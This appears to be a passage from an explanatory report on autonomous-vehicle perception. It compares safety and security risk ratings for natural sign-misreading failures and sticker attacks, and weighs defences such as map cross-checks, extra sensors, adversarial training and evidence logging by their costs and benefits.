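The closest natural failure in the study occurs when a network misses an object in conditions unlike its training data and the car hits it. Pavlitska and colleagues assessed this failure with the safety method in ISO 26262 rather than ISO 21448. The method rates severity, exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and controllability (whether anyone can still prevent the harm), which together determine how strict the development process has to be. In this case, the severity is a fatal injury, and the safety goal is reliable detection in varied and unfamiliar conditions.

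The researchers also rated the security threat of an attacker deliberately putting an object unfamiliar to the network in front of the car. They gave it the same ratings as the sticker, and justified the medium feasibility by saying that such an input is rare. Rarity matters for a natural failure, but an attacker can bring the object along, so by effort alone the feasibility might well be high. This shows how easily the two kinds of rating get mixed up, even in a study designed to keep them apart.

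Impossible outputs also ranked differently under the two methods. Pavlitska and colleagues rated them a relatively minor safety problem but a larger security one, because an attacker could produce them on purpose. They acknowledge that they had no incident data and based all the ratings on their own judgement.

The sticker's "high risk" rating can't be added to the safety result or ranked against it. Suppose the natural failure causes 10 crashes a year and each sticker causes 0.1 on average. If nobody puts up a sticker, the attack causes no crashes. With 100 stickers it causes as many as the natural failure, and with 1,000 it causes ten times as many. The sticker's impact and feasibility are the same in all three cases.

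The safety analysis doesn't produce a number of crashes either. An exposure rating for fog reflects how often cars drive in fog, not how often the network misses something there. Each method can still help engineers prioritize the problems on its own list.

### What each defence is good for

Because the two assessments are separate, a defence that helps against both risks may look less valuable in each assessment than it is. The next table sorts the main defences by what they do. Its figures come from different experiments, so they don't show which defence is best.

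| Defence | Natural misreadings | Attacks | Measured cost or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a map | Reduces harm | Reduces harm, even if a bag hides the sign | No separate measurement found |
| Several types of sensor | Reduces harm | Reduces harm if the attack affects only cameras | No separate measurement found |
| Slower approach to junctions | Reduces harm | Reduces harm | In simulation, a hiding attack worked in all runs at 35 mph and 10% at 25 mph |
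| Training on rare conditions | Main benefit | Sometimes helps | Errors on signs with real damage fell from 9.9% to 4.6% |
| Training against attacks | Can help or harm | Main benefit | On CIFAR-10, accuracy in fog fell from 90.4% to 72.7% |
| Removing attacks from images | Can add errors | Main benefit | Accuracy rose from 0.3% to 48.5% under attack but fell from 99.7% to 86.4% otherwise |
| Different models across vehicles | Little effect on the average | Limits how many cars fail together | No road measurement found |
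| Reports of tampering | Also reveals worn signs | Shortens the attack | No measurement found |
| Preserved camera images | Helps find the cause | Helps recognise the attack | No measurement found |

Comparing the camera's reading of a sign with a map or with other drivers' behaviour works against both natural and deliberate errors. UNECE recommends comparing data sources to guard against people who falsify a vehicle's driving data, and the same principle applies to signs.

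Lidar or radar could detect the vehicle behind the empty-road sticker, because the sticker doesn't change the vehicle's shape. These sensors are less useful for signs, because lidar can detect a sign's flat plate but the camera still has to read the speed limit. More sensors also give attackers more to interfere with, and NHTSA's guidance lists jamming and spoofing of both lidar and radar.

Slowing down at junctions helps equally whether a hedge or a sticker hides the sign. But it delays every trip, and a car that slows where other drivers don't expect it may be hit from behind. The traffic cone protests also showed that people can exploit a cautious rule to stop cars.

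### The price of resistance to attack

Training against attacks doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. The SeoulTech team's training on generated damage didn't reduce it in the team's tests, so those results suggest the training is worth using no matter how rare attacks are.

Where a defence does cost accuracy, Raff and colleagues' calculation can be adapted to one that stops only some attacks. Let c be the accuracy it loses on ordinary signs and b the accuracy it gains on attacked ones, with r again the share of altered signs and k the relative harm of an error caused by an attack. The defence breaks even when

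(1 − r) × c = r × k × b

In the table, the defence that removes attacks from images loses 13.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary signs and gains 48.2 on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, it is worth using only if attackers have altered at least 22% of signs. If an error caused by an attack is 100,000 times as harmful as other errors, the threshold falls to about one sign in 360,000. In the invented fleet, attackers have altered the sign in only one encounter in a million, so the defence wouldn't be worth using even then.

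The threshold is probably still too low for real cars. In the SeoulTech test, the attack fooled the undefended classifier almost every time. If attacks work on a production car only one time in fifteen, as in the rooftop tests, a defence would prevent about one fifteenth as many errors, and the threshold would rise to about one altered sign in 24,000. The loss of ordinary accuracy on a complete car could also be larger or smaller than in these small classifiers.

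An overall accuracy figure can hide losses in particular conditions. On CIFAR-10, the training that reduced accuracy in fog raised it by slightly more in one type of noise. A manufacturer that averaged the two would see a small improvement, even though fog is common on the road and that type of noise may not be.

### Limiting and recognising attacks

Using different models can be expensive for a single manufacturer. If each model needs its own 30 million km of test driving, two models need 60 million km. Diversity between manufacturers adds no cost where their systems already differ.

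Reports of tampering limit how long an attack lasts. A highway authority could give drivers and road workers an easy way to report strange marks on signs, and share the reports with manufacturers. Most reports would probably be about ordinary damage, which also needs repair. Subtle stickers might go unreported.

Preserving evidence increases q, the share of successful attacks that someone recognises and records, so an empty record would be a better reason to think attacks are rare. UNECE requires manufacturers to log data that helps detect cyberattacks, make sure they can be investigated later, and report new ones to the authorities at least once a year. But manufacturers that don't regard an altered sign as a cyberattack may not keep evidence that a sign was altered.

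The regulation also doesn't require manufacturers to keep camera images. A log might record only that the car detected no stop sign, and that entry would be the same whether the cause was rust, a branch or a sticker. A few seconds of video from before each suspected misreading could distinguish these causes, but it would also show passers-by and other people's cars. Manufacturers would have to decide how long to keep the footage and who may see it.
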